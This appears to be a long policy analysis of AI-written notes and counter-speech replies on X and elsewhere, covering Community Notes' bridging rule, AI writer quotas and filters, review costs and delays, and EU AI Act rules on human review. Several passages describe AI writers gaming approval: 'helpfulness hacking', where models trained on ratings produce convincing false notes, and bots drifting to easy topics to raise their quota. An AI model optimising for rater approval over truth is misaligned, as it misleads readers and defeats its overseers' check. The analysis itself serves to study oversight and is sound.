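DiResta built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. Because the system is new and still makes mistakes, DiResta approves each note herself before it goes to the raters. Her notes therefore need approval from both an expert and the crowd.

The two often differ. One of her notes corrected a false story that James Talarico, a Texas politician, had been in a mental institution. Writers proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts about it, and only about 2% had been rated helpful when she checked. Hers had received five ratings. Notes about harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer got a hostile reception.

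The bot had started writing about health partly because it needed more successful notes to keep up its output. DiResta's approval could keep each note accurate, but the need for good ratings still shifted the bot's work away from the rumours she had built it to answer.

She had already documented a clearer failure in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). After the Los Angeles primary in June, posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. In fact, an automated feed had loaded the other candidates' votes a minute before his. County records showed that Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Donald Trump called the claim false.

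DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. Fifty-one corrected it, including 13 written by AI, and X published none of them. An outside tool that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones put nearly all of these in the deadlocked group. DiResta concludes that when one faction wants to believe a claim, its disbelief can block the correction.

The raters also stopped eight false notes arguing that the fraud was real, and an early collaborative note that confirmed the misleading screenshot was authentic without correcting what people inferred from it. Because no notes were published, the detection rate and the false-rejection rate were both 100%. No note spread a falsehood, but the posts had about 25 million views and no correction.

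Los Angeles was probably not an isolated case. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 189 X posts that spread false claims about the midterms and found notes on only 13. Raters may not be to blame for all of the other 176, because the count doesn't measure how many had a good note waiting for approval.

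### How few raters can block a note

In the earlier example, suppose all 80 left-leaning raters approve a note. It still needs approval from 8 of the 20 right-leaning raters to reach a score of 0.4. If 13 of those 20 reject it, the score is 0.375 and the note fails, although 87 of the 100 raters approved it.

This makes it much easier to block a note than to force one through. A group can stop a correction with enough votes from its own side, but to publish a falsehood it needs support from both sides, or accounts that have spent months voting like the other side. De and colleagues cite Truong and colleagues (2025), who found that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes, and Nudo and colleagues (2026), who found that a very active minority can make helpfulness scores unstable. Collaborative notes seem especially vulnerable because they typically have an audience of five, so two or three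 determined people could decide the outcome.

Manipulation is hard to tell apart from sincere disagreement, but the two need different remedies. X could detect accounts that vote together and discount their ratings. If it also discounted the ratings of thousands of people who honestly believe that an election was rigged, it would be giving up the principle that raters decide. DiResta's account of Los Angeles gives no evidence of an organised campaign, and the deadlock could have happened without one.

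### Helpful, acceptable and true

Raters' feedback suggests that they favored AI notes for their tone and sources, since they judged AI and human claims to be wrong about equally often. In Li and Bakker's experiment, raters who found fault with a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%), but they were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). Purnell's much larger dataset has the same pattern. AI notes also got more credit for good sources, and the sources they cited were somewhat more reliable by outside ratings.

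Raters could approve a polished note that is false. Li, De and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking", and warn that stronger models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. They also propose training models on the community's ratings. A second model would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a note, and the writing model would learn to produce notes with a high predicted bridging score. It could learn to cite better sources and write more fairly, but it would also learn whatever else wins raters over. Because it would be trained to win their approval, that approval would no longer be an independent check on its notes.

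*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. This is reassuring, but the notes were written before AI writers joined and covered a subject with plenty of good sources. The accuracy rate of published notes also doesn't show how many accurate notes are never published. Passing the bridging requirement seems to be a fairly good sign that a note can be trusted, but failing it seems to be weak evidence that a note is wrong.

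To judge value alignment, a reviewer can check a draft against a standard written in advance, such as a fact-checker's code or a charity's guidelines. Bridging instead rewards notes that opposing camps among the current raters both accept, so the standard changes when the raters or their opinions change. If both camps share a prejudice, a note that reflects it can pass. If one camp stops trusting election officials, notes that cite them start to fail, even though the officials are as reliable as before.

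Bridging does have an advantage over the averages in the perceived-slant study, because the larger party can't outvote the smaller one. It also makes it much harder for one operator to impose its views on each note, as FactFinderAI's owners could have done with their own approver. An organisation that wants to be acceptable to both sides has good reason to use bridging, but one that promises to be accurate or to defend particular people would still need someone to check the replies against that promise.

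### Could the rule work for replies to hate?

Some raters may reject a reply to a hateful post because they agree with the post. In the simplified example, a reply that everyone on one side approves still fails if more than 60% of the other side rejects it. To approve a reply that condemns contempt for immigrants, some raters would have to accept criticism of themselves, whereas raters of the Los Angeles notes only had to accept a vote count.

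Hostility doesn't always follow party lines either. Antisemitism, for example, exists on both the left and the right. If hostile raters are spread evenly across the two sides, the viewpoint term can't account for their rejections, so the formula counts them as evidence that the reply is unhelpful. With the same numbers as before, a reply fails if more than 30% of the raters on each side are hostile, even if everyone else approves it.

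The people under attack have the opposite problem, because there may be too few of them to change the score much. Bridging protects large camps from each other, but it gives no extra weight to a small group with the most at stake. Suppose the people under attack make up 2% of the raters on each side, and all of them reject a reply because it half-accepts a stereotype. If all the other raters like the reply, these objections lower its score by only 0.02.

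Community Notes also suit hateful posts badly, because many of these posts contain an insult or a generalisation but no specific fact to correct. DiResta found that raters frequently reject notes that go beyond a post's narrow factual claim, for instance by adding research on how rare voter fraud is. Answering a stereotype usually requires that kind of wider context. Writers who learned to satisfy the raters would probably correct an occasional statistic and not respond to the contempt. Li, De and colleagues expect AI notes to drift towards a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, which would be a poor way to support the person a post insults.

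Still, the rule would have stopped much of what FactFinderAI posted, perhaps most of its 151,000 replies, which could have been an improvement. Raters who supported Israel and raters who supported the Palestinians are very unlikely to have agreed on "white colonizers", or on the denial that babies in Gaza were dying of cold. But notes on divisive topics can still be approved. Purnell found that X published 13.2% of AI notes about war and conflict and 15.8% of those about politics. Both rates were well above those for human notes, though the posts they addressed may again have differed.

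Bridging could be more useful if it applied to only part of a reply. An organisation could state in its published mandate that it condemns attacks on people for their ethnicity, and not ask raters to vote on that. It could then ask raters with opposing views on immigration whether the reply's figures are fair and whether the reply takes a side on policy.

The organisation could go further by leaving out raters who reject that basic rule, or by letting members of the targeted group veto a reply that misrepresents them. Both changes would give more power to whoever selects the raters, and people trust Community Notes largely because no central authority decides. Nobody seems to have tried either change on hateful posts.

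## What approval costs in delay and labour

Community Notes raters are volunteers, but an organisation that approves its own replies has to find reviewers and usually pay them. Suppose it drafts 10,000 replies a day and each reviewer has seven productive hours. At 30 seconds per reply, reading them takes 83 hours, or about 12 reviewers. At two minutes, it takes 333 hours, or about 48 reviewers. At eight minutes, the average for Martone and colleagues' experts, it takes 1,333 hours, or about 190 reviewers.

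Covering all seven days with reviewers who each work five raises the number needed from 48 to about 67, before holidays and sick leave. If review costs a hypothetical $20 an hour, the two-minute check costs 67 cents a reply, or about $2.4 million a year, and the 30-second check costs 17 cents, or about $600,000 a year.

The cost per error stopped is more informative. In the earlier example, reviewers stopped 160 of the 200 bad drafts, at about two hours of review time, or $42, each. If a filter removes the obvious cases first and reviewers catch only 20 of the remaining 40 bad drafts, each error caught takes about 16 hours of review and costs over $300.

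### What faster reading changes

Cutting the check from two minutes to 30 seconds saves 250 hours a day. If the shorter check lowered the detection rate from 80% to 60%, the organisation would publish 40 more bad replies a day, or one for about every six hours of work saved.

How far the rate would fall depends on the kind of error. Thirty seconds is enough to notice an insult or a reply that argues against its own side, but not to look up a statistic. Haste may also make reviewers defer more to the AI, as it seemed to in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment. But Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that extra time doesn't guarantee better judgement.

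Faster reading also exposes each reviewer to more hate. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each draft reads 210 hateful posts in a seven-hour day, and one who spends 30 seconds reads 840. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on Community Notes, lists psychological harm to volunteers exposed to harmful content as an ethical concern, but gives no measure of it. Meta, which runs its own version of Community Notes, uses software to make posts that probably break its rules less prominent to volunteers. A counter-speech organisation can't do much of that, because its reviewers have to read the hateful post to judge the reply. It can limit how many posts each person reads in a day, but then it needs more reviewers.

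### How X saves its raters' attention

X's raters can ignore a note, and a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X publishes it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, measured how much of the raters' attention their own AI writer, Community Writer, used between 2 and 29 June. Community Writer operates through several accounts, which is consistent with DiResta's report that X runs the dominant AI writers.

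| | Community Writer's share of the total |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes published | 52% |
| Views of published notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

For each rating it used, Community Writer got almost four times as many notes published as all the other writers combined. Excluding notes it later deleted, its note came first 60% of the time when it and another writer both proposed notes on a post. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and were content with it, but some of those posts may never have interested a human writer.

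The comparison doesn't adjust for which posts each writer chose or what each writer cost to run. X keeps weak notes away from raters in four ways, which account for much of the saving.

New AI writers have to pass a test on their 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A small model trained on past ratings also scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. These thresholds are low, and only five of the 65 accounts that started the process failed on these scores. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything for raters.

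After admission, a quota limits how many notes a writer can submit. It depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (*H* − *N*) / (*H* + *N* + *U*),

where *H* is the number of notes rated helpful, *N* the number rated not helpful and *U* the number still undecided. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500, the maximum. If raters reject eight of its last ten decided notes, the limit drops to two. Human writers, who have no such quota, average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful on notes with enough ratings to count. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

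Community Writer also uses models to filter posts and drafts. One predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and others reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or whose sources don't match the post's images. Over the four weeks, the first model passed 17% of the 682,889 posts in the largest feed of candidates. Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and sent raters notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 of those 8,981 posts got a published note. At two minutes per draft, reading one draft for each post with a drafted note would have taken about 2,560 hours, compared with about 300 hours for only the posts whose notes reached raters.

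Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. Deleted notes still count against the quota, so it can't submit large numbers of weak notes and keep the few that do well.

### What the filters lose

Some of the loss is measurable. The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a note that X published, and 55.8% remained after the first filter. Community Writer therefore skipped about a quarter of the posts in its feed where a successful note was known to be possible, although human writers covered them.

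In the filter's training data, a post is labelled as worth answering only if it got a published note. Posts like those about the Los Angeles vote count, where raters deadlocked over accurate corrections, are therefore labelled as not worth answering. A model trained on enough of these posts will skip similar rumours, so raters will have fewer such corrections to rate even if they later become more willing to accept them.

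The quota adds to this pressure. Suppose half of a writer's notes are about harmless subjects, with a 25% hit rate, and half are about election rumours, with a 5% hit rate. The writer's overall hit rate is 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. If it drops the election rumours, its hit rate rises to 25% and it can submit 500.

Filters can also learn the raters' mistakes. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, had GPT-4.1 check 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. About 11% cited irrelevant evidence, and another 14% misrepresented their sources. One note answered a false claim about COVID vaccines and heart disease by linking to a page about heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. These results show that raters miss bad sourcing. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but they didn't test whether fluency was the reason. A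 note can be true even if its source doesn't support it, which may be why medical professionals found 98% of COVID notes accurate in the study mentioned earlier.

A model trained to predict approval is not trained to reject the kinds of bad sourcing that raters usually accept. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) also warns that AI writers trained on similar data could make notes more alike and crowd out minority views. An organisation using such filters could send its reviewers a small random share of the rejected drafts and have experts check some of the approved ones against their sources. These checks would use some of the time saved but would show what the filters get wrong.

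### How late approved notes arrive

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites two average delays for notes on X. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.7 hours from the original post to the published note. Mohammadi and colleagues report 26 hours, but they start counting only once someone has written the note.

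A few very slow notes raise both averages. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 61.4 hours but a median of only 18.1. All the figures below predate AI writers.

| Source | Period measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Health post to first note | Median 10.4 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | First note to first verdict | Median 7.2 hours |
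| Chuai and colleagues | Post to published note | Median 18.1 hours, average 61.4 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post to published note | Average 65.7 hours |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Written note to published note | Average 26 hours |

For health posts, more than half of the typical wait passed before raters had anything to approve. AI writers can shorten that part a lot. They now receive posts from X's largest feed at a median age of about three hours, and a tenth of the posts within nine minutes of publication. As drafting gets faster, approval will account for more of the remaining delay.

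A post keeps spreading while a reply awaits approval. Chuai and colleagues studied posts that later received a published note, and found that half of the reposts from the first 36 hours came within the first 6.25. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of this delay. They compared posts from spring 2023 that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%, but reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6%, because so many people had shared it before the note appeared.

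| Time from post to published note | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 0.1% |

Posts that get fast notes may differ from posts that get slow ones, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Very late notes may even have drawn attention to old posts. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies after the note than Slaughter and colleagues estimated they would have without one.

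Replies that need no approval are much faster. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the first fact-checking comment appeared after a median of six minutes, while the first Community Note took 9.7 hours just to be written. But those comments had passed no check, and readers may have had to scroll through many others to find them.

### Why the queue matters more than the reading

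Two minutes of reading barely affects a reply's usefulness. If a post's reposts tail off with a constant half-life of 6.25 hours, the share still to come after a delay of *t* hours is

2^(−*t*/6.25).

A reply held for a two-minute check then misses about 0.4% of the remaining reposts, while one that waits six hours for a free reviewer misses nearly half. Reposting doesn't decline this regularly in practice, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

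Long waits come from surges. If the 10,000 drafts arrive evenly around the clock, 14 reviewers on duty at all times can just keep up. If drafts then arrive at double the rate for six hours, a backlog of about 2,500 builds up, and the last draft to arrive waits nearly six hours. Clearing the backlog would take a month because the reviewers have almost no spare capacity. With 20 reviewers on duty, the longest wait is a little over two hours and the backlog clears in less than eight, but the organisation pays six extra people who have little to do on a normal day.

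Misleading posts are likely to surge when replies matter most. Wu and colleagues found that spikes in misleading health posts coincided with outbreaks, vaccine news and policy debates. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in England after the Southport stabbings. Only one of the 1,060 posts these accounts shared at the height of the riots received a note.

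Community Writer handles the newest posts first within each priority level, so a backlog doesn't hold up replies to posts that are still spreading. An approval team could do the same and discard drafts for posts more than two days old, since replying could bring those posts new attention. It should make exceptions for victims who still want an answer.

### Delay, too few notes and disagreement

Not every missing correction is simply delayed. In NewsGuard's October 2026 check of false midterm claims, 93.1% of the 189 posts had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* quotes NewsGuard calling this 93.1% of false claims, but it is a percentage of posts. IBTimes UK reports that the unflagged posts spread 23 of the 27 claims NewsGuard was tracking.

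A post can lack a note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, the raters disagreed, or approval is still pending. NewsGuard's count doesn't separate these causes. One post, which presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County as proof of fraud, had gone more than seven months without a note. X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so slow approval can't explain a gap that long.

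The accurate notes on the Los Angeles rumour got plenty of ratings, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, so disagreement was the main obstacle. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election had accurate notes that X had not displayed (Fortune, 2024). The count doesn't show whether those notes lacked ratings or agreement.

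Across the whole system, too few ratings and too little agreement both seem to keep many notes from being published. The Oversight Board cites Mohammadi and colleagues' finding that X published 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, while 87.7% were still labelled as needing more ratings. That label covers both notes that few people had rated and notes that raters disagreed about. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings to be published but not enough agreement.

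Meta publishes about 6% of its community notes. Mündges (2026) argues for professional fact-checkers in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*. He compares the 900 notes published in the first six months of Meta's programme with the about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU that carried fact-checkers' labels over a similar period. The comparison is lopsided because one fact-check can label many copies of a claim.

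Each cause of delay needs its own remedy. AI writers can supply missing notes, but they also give raters more to read. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that competing notes may split the available ratings between them. In their data, the post with the most notes, Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, had 90, none of them published. More reviewers or better filters help when drafts are waiting to be read, but only a change in the rule or in people's minds can resolve a deadlock. An organisation with its own approvers can have an editor settle disagreements in minutes, but what appears then depends on the editor's values.

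### Cheaper forms of review

An organisation that lacks the time or staff to approve every reply can check only some of them. The table uses the same 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are bad. Each check takes two minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad replies they see. In the second row, software flags a fifth of the drafts as risky, including 70% of the bad ones.

| What people review | Hours a day | Bad replies published |
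|---|---|---|
| Every reply before it appears | 333 | 40 |
| The riskiest 20% before they appear | 67 | 88 |
| A random 20% before they appear | 67 | 168 |
| A random 5% after they appear | 17 | 200, about 8 removed later |

Requiring human approval for every reply still lets through errors that reviewers can't recognise in the time they have, such as an outdated fact in a well-written reply, and anything they agree with too readily. During a surge, it also delays good replies.

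**Approving only risky replies** works well for the delay and labour it adds, if the software can tell which replies are risky. No person saw 60 of the 88 bad replies that get through. Most of those will look harmless to the software, like FactFinderAI's polite reply about the hostages. Also flagging every reply on certain subjects, such as a current death or an election result, would catch more of them but send reviewers many more good drafts.

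**Approving templates** moves nearly all the work to the start. Carefully reviewing 50 standard replies for 30 minutes each takes 25 hours, less than a tenth of one day's work under full approval. Reviewers can check every fact, and in Bär and colleagues' experiment ready-made warnings did better than tailored ones. The errors come from matching an approved reply to the wrong post, such as a joke or a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. A mistake in a template also appears in every reply that uses it, and a statistic can go out of date. X already reuses approved notes automatically on posts with the same image or link. That kind of match is much safer than asking a model whether two posts mean the same thing, although a caption can still change the claim an image is used to make.

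If reviewers only check a sample of replies after publication, every bad reply reaches at least some readers, and only readers are likely to notice the ones outside the sample. A sample of 500 would put the error rate at 2%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a sharp rise. It would also reveal slant across many replies. But it has only a 5% chance of including any particular reply, so it offers little protection against a single disastrous one.

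An organisation could **relax review as a system proves reliable**, using the early checks as evidence, but that evidence builds up slowly. If reviewers find no bad replies in *n* randomly chosen drafts, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, by the usual 95% standard. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad therefore takes about 3,000 clean drafts, or 3,750 if reviewers catch only 80% of bad ones. The organisation would have to start again whenever it changed the model or its instructions, since an overnight update was enough to make Grok praise Hitler. News events can also produce kinds of post that none of the earlier drafts answered.

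X gives writers with good records higher quotas, but raters still judge every note. Mündges presents a proposal from European fact-checkers for a "fast lane" in which platforms would publish certified fact-checkers' notes without waiting for raters to agree. This would have put accurate corrections on the Los Angeles posts within hours. It would also let through the fact-checkers' mistakes and any slant they share, because raters with opposing views could not stop them.

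The methods that need less labour can be combined. An organisation could use approved templates for common claims, have people check replies about deaths, named individuals and breaking news, and check a daily sample of the rest. On a day with 5,000 template replies, 1,000 risky drafts and a sample of 500 others, reviewers would check 1,500 replies. At two minutes each, that would take 50 hours, plus time to update the templates. About seven reviewers could do it, leaving money for extra staff during a surge.

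## What the law counts as human review

EU law doesn't require anyone to approve an AI-written reply before it appears. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, an organisation that publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In July 2026, the European Commission explained what it accepts as review, and a quick click on "approve" doesn't qualify.

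### Article 14 and automation bias

The Act's general rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or border control. The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. This requirement is weak because a provider could plausibly meet it with an on-screen warning, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers then catch more errors. In the experiments on deference, warnings did little about slant.

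The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as live face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Most reply bots aren't high-risk, and elections are the most likely reason one would be. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that the list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or the way people vote. A party's bot that defends its candidate during a campaign would probably count, but a charity's bot that answers racist posts probably wouldn't, even if some readers changed their vote. A European version of DiResta's election-rumour bot would be harder to classify, because its purpose is accuracy but a correction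 can help one candidate.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so adding an approver wouldn't change the classification. Approval also looks like a weak basis for claiming the exemption for election tools whose output people are "not directly exposed to". An operator might argue that voters see only what a person has approved, but voters would still be reading the model's words, and the exemption's examples are tools for organising a campaign.

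Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were due that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include election tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

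### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers ordinary reply bots. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes bots on social networks among its examples. A single reply can count as an interaction, even if the bot starts the exchange.

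The notice has to be clear from the first contact. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant". The bot must also disclose what it is when someone asks. Hutchins told his model it was "a calm, confident human being", which is the kind of design this rule forbids. The Commission adds that AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they act. If FactFinderAI counted as an agent, it would have had to tell readers who ran the account, which they wouldn't have learned from having a person approve its replies.

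The provider doesn't need to give this notice if people act as the main interlocutors and have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's text. Being able to step in isn't enough, so the provider must still give the notice when a person only monitors an automatic bot.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. A grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Marking will probably do little for counter-speech, because most replies are too short. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan, 2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, treats text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) as often unable to carry a reliable watermark. Readers of most replies will therefore depend on a visible label.

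### When a reviewed reply needs no label

The duty to add a visible label falls on deployers, the organisations or people who use an AI system. It covers AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission takes these to include politics, public health and fundamental rights. A reply about migrants and public finances would count, but one like "Evidence please?" might not, because the Commission excludes short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.

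A deployer must meet two conditions to leave off the label. The first is human review or editorial control. The Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and says it must include fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor who can change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't meet the condition. The exemption no longer applies if an AI substantively changes the text after a person has approved it.

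The other condition is that a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Their identity and contact details should be easy to find.

These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A court could accept a lighter check, since Article 50 itself requires only "a process of human review or editorial control".

If the Commission's reading holds, much of the approval in earlier cases would not count as human review. Volunteers who pressed a button on Words of Iron 500 times in a day weren't checking facts. The Zurich team would also have had difficulty meeting the standard, because no fact-check could have confirmed the biographies its models invented. Martone and colleagues' experts probably would have met it, but they took eight minutes per reply.

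Careful review takes a lot of staff time and automatic labelling takes almost none, so an organisation that only wants to comply with the law will label every reply without reviewing any. An organisation that reviews carefully can drop the label, and readers then can't tell that AI wrote the reply. The young activists whom Dinkar and colleagues consulted wanted readers to be told. An organisation is free to both review its replies and label them.

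Readers also can't tell from the exemption whether a reply is slanted. A partisan account with good fact-checkers and a published address could post accurate but one-sided replies without a label. Newspapers can do the same, so this isn't obviously a defect in the law, but it means an organisation can't cite the exemption as evidence that its replies fit anyone's values.

Individuals get a wider exemption. Someone who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity has none of the deployer's duties, so a volunteer who uses a chatbot to help answer hateful posts doesn't need to label the replies. If the volunteer acts on behalf of a charity, the charity's duties apply. Tools like Words of Iron are harder to classify, because one group supplies the replies but thousands of people post them from their own accounts.

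### Three bots under the same rules

Suppose three organisations in the EU use AI to answer posts about immigration. The first organisation's bot posts automatically. At the second, an employee glances at each draft and clicks "approve". The third is a named charity whose staff check the facts, edit each draft and post it themselves.

| | Automatic | Approved by a click | Edited by a named charity |
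|---|---|---|---|
| Must people be told they are dealing with an AI? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Must the text carry an AI label? | Yes | Yes | No, if the charity accepts editorial responsibility |
| Does Article 14 apply? | Only if the bot is meant to influence votes, and only from December 2027 | Same | Same |

The click therefore gives the second organisation almost no legal benefit. It may still stop some insults, so it is worth keeping, but the organisation should label its replies as if nobody had read them.

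The law is less clear about approved templates. If staff carefully review a standard reply and software posts it word for word, the text probably keeps its exemption from labelling. The bot probably still has to identify itself, because no person sends the reply. If a model adapts the template to each post, the text also loses its exemption.

Community Notes raters would have trouble meeting the conditions, because they don't have to know the subject and aren't legally responsible for what X publishes. X labels AI-written notes whether or not the raters meet them.

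The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with an annual turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms. The AI Office would probably handle Grok's replies on X.

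Deployers outside the EU have to comply if they foresee people in the EU using the output. FactFinderAI urged Germany to recognise Palestine, so its owners had good reason to expect European readers. A regulator would have to identify those owners before it could enforce the rules against them.

Organisations can sign the code of practice to make it easier to show that they comply. By 18 November 2026, 219 had signed the part for deployers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). Neither X nor xAI is on the list, and Meta has signed only the part for providers.

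### Complaints, California and the Oversight Board

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform can remove a post fully automatically. If a user complains that the platform wrongly removed a post or suspended an account, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

This rule doesn't require anyone to review a bot's reply, because the reply isn't a moderation decision. The rule becomes relevant if a platform removes the reply or bans the account, and it can also help someone who reports an unlawful reply and wants to challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. Even then, "supervision" is looser than approval, since one employee could supervise many complaints without deciding each one.

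California's bot-disclosure law, passed in 2018, is much narrower than Article 50. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only where the operator means to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote, and most counter-speech does neither. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An operator could argue that one click to approve each reply makes each post the result of a person. That click might therefore take an account outside California's law, even though it achieves almost nothing under the Commission's guidelines.

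The Oversight Board opened an inquiry in 2026 into the use of language models in moderation. It was taking public comments in October and has probably not finished. The inquiry concerns decisions about posts more than replies to them, but a counter-speech system also has to recognise hate before answering it. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment submitted by CyberWell, a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption used a juice-box emoji as a code for Jews. A reviewer who didn't know the code could misjudge a reply to such a post, which supports the Commission's demand for relevant knowledge.

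### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person is supposedly in control, and when the system fails, that person is blamed instead of whoever built or chose it.

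Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The Zurich researchers offered this reassurance about counter-speech when they cited their manual review to defend an experiment that broke the forum's rules. Blame could also shift to reviewers, because someone who approves hundreds of drafts a day will eventually pass a terrible one and be on record as having approved it.

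Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would suit a foreign ministry that wanted to automate its replies. It fits a charity less well, though the charity could present the same evidence to its trustees and to the people it defends.

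The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are more hopeful in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person to a system can create new kinds of failure, rather than simply combining the strengths of people and machines. They argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role and then design the whole system around it. That role could be to correct errors, but it could also be to explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow it down or protect someone's dignity.

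The distinction is useful for counter-speech because these roles need different things. A reviewer who is there to correct errors needs time, sources and the power to reject replies. Someone who answers for the replies needs to be publicly named and have real control over publication, and can be worth having even if they catch few mistakes. A victim who wants human support may get little from an approver who never contacts them.

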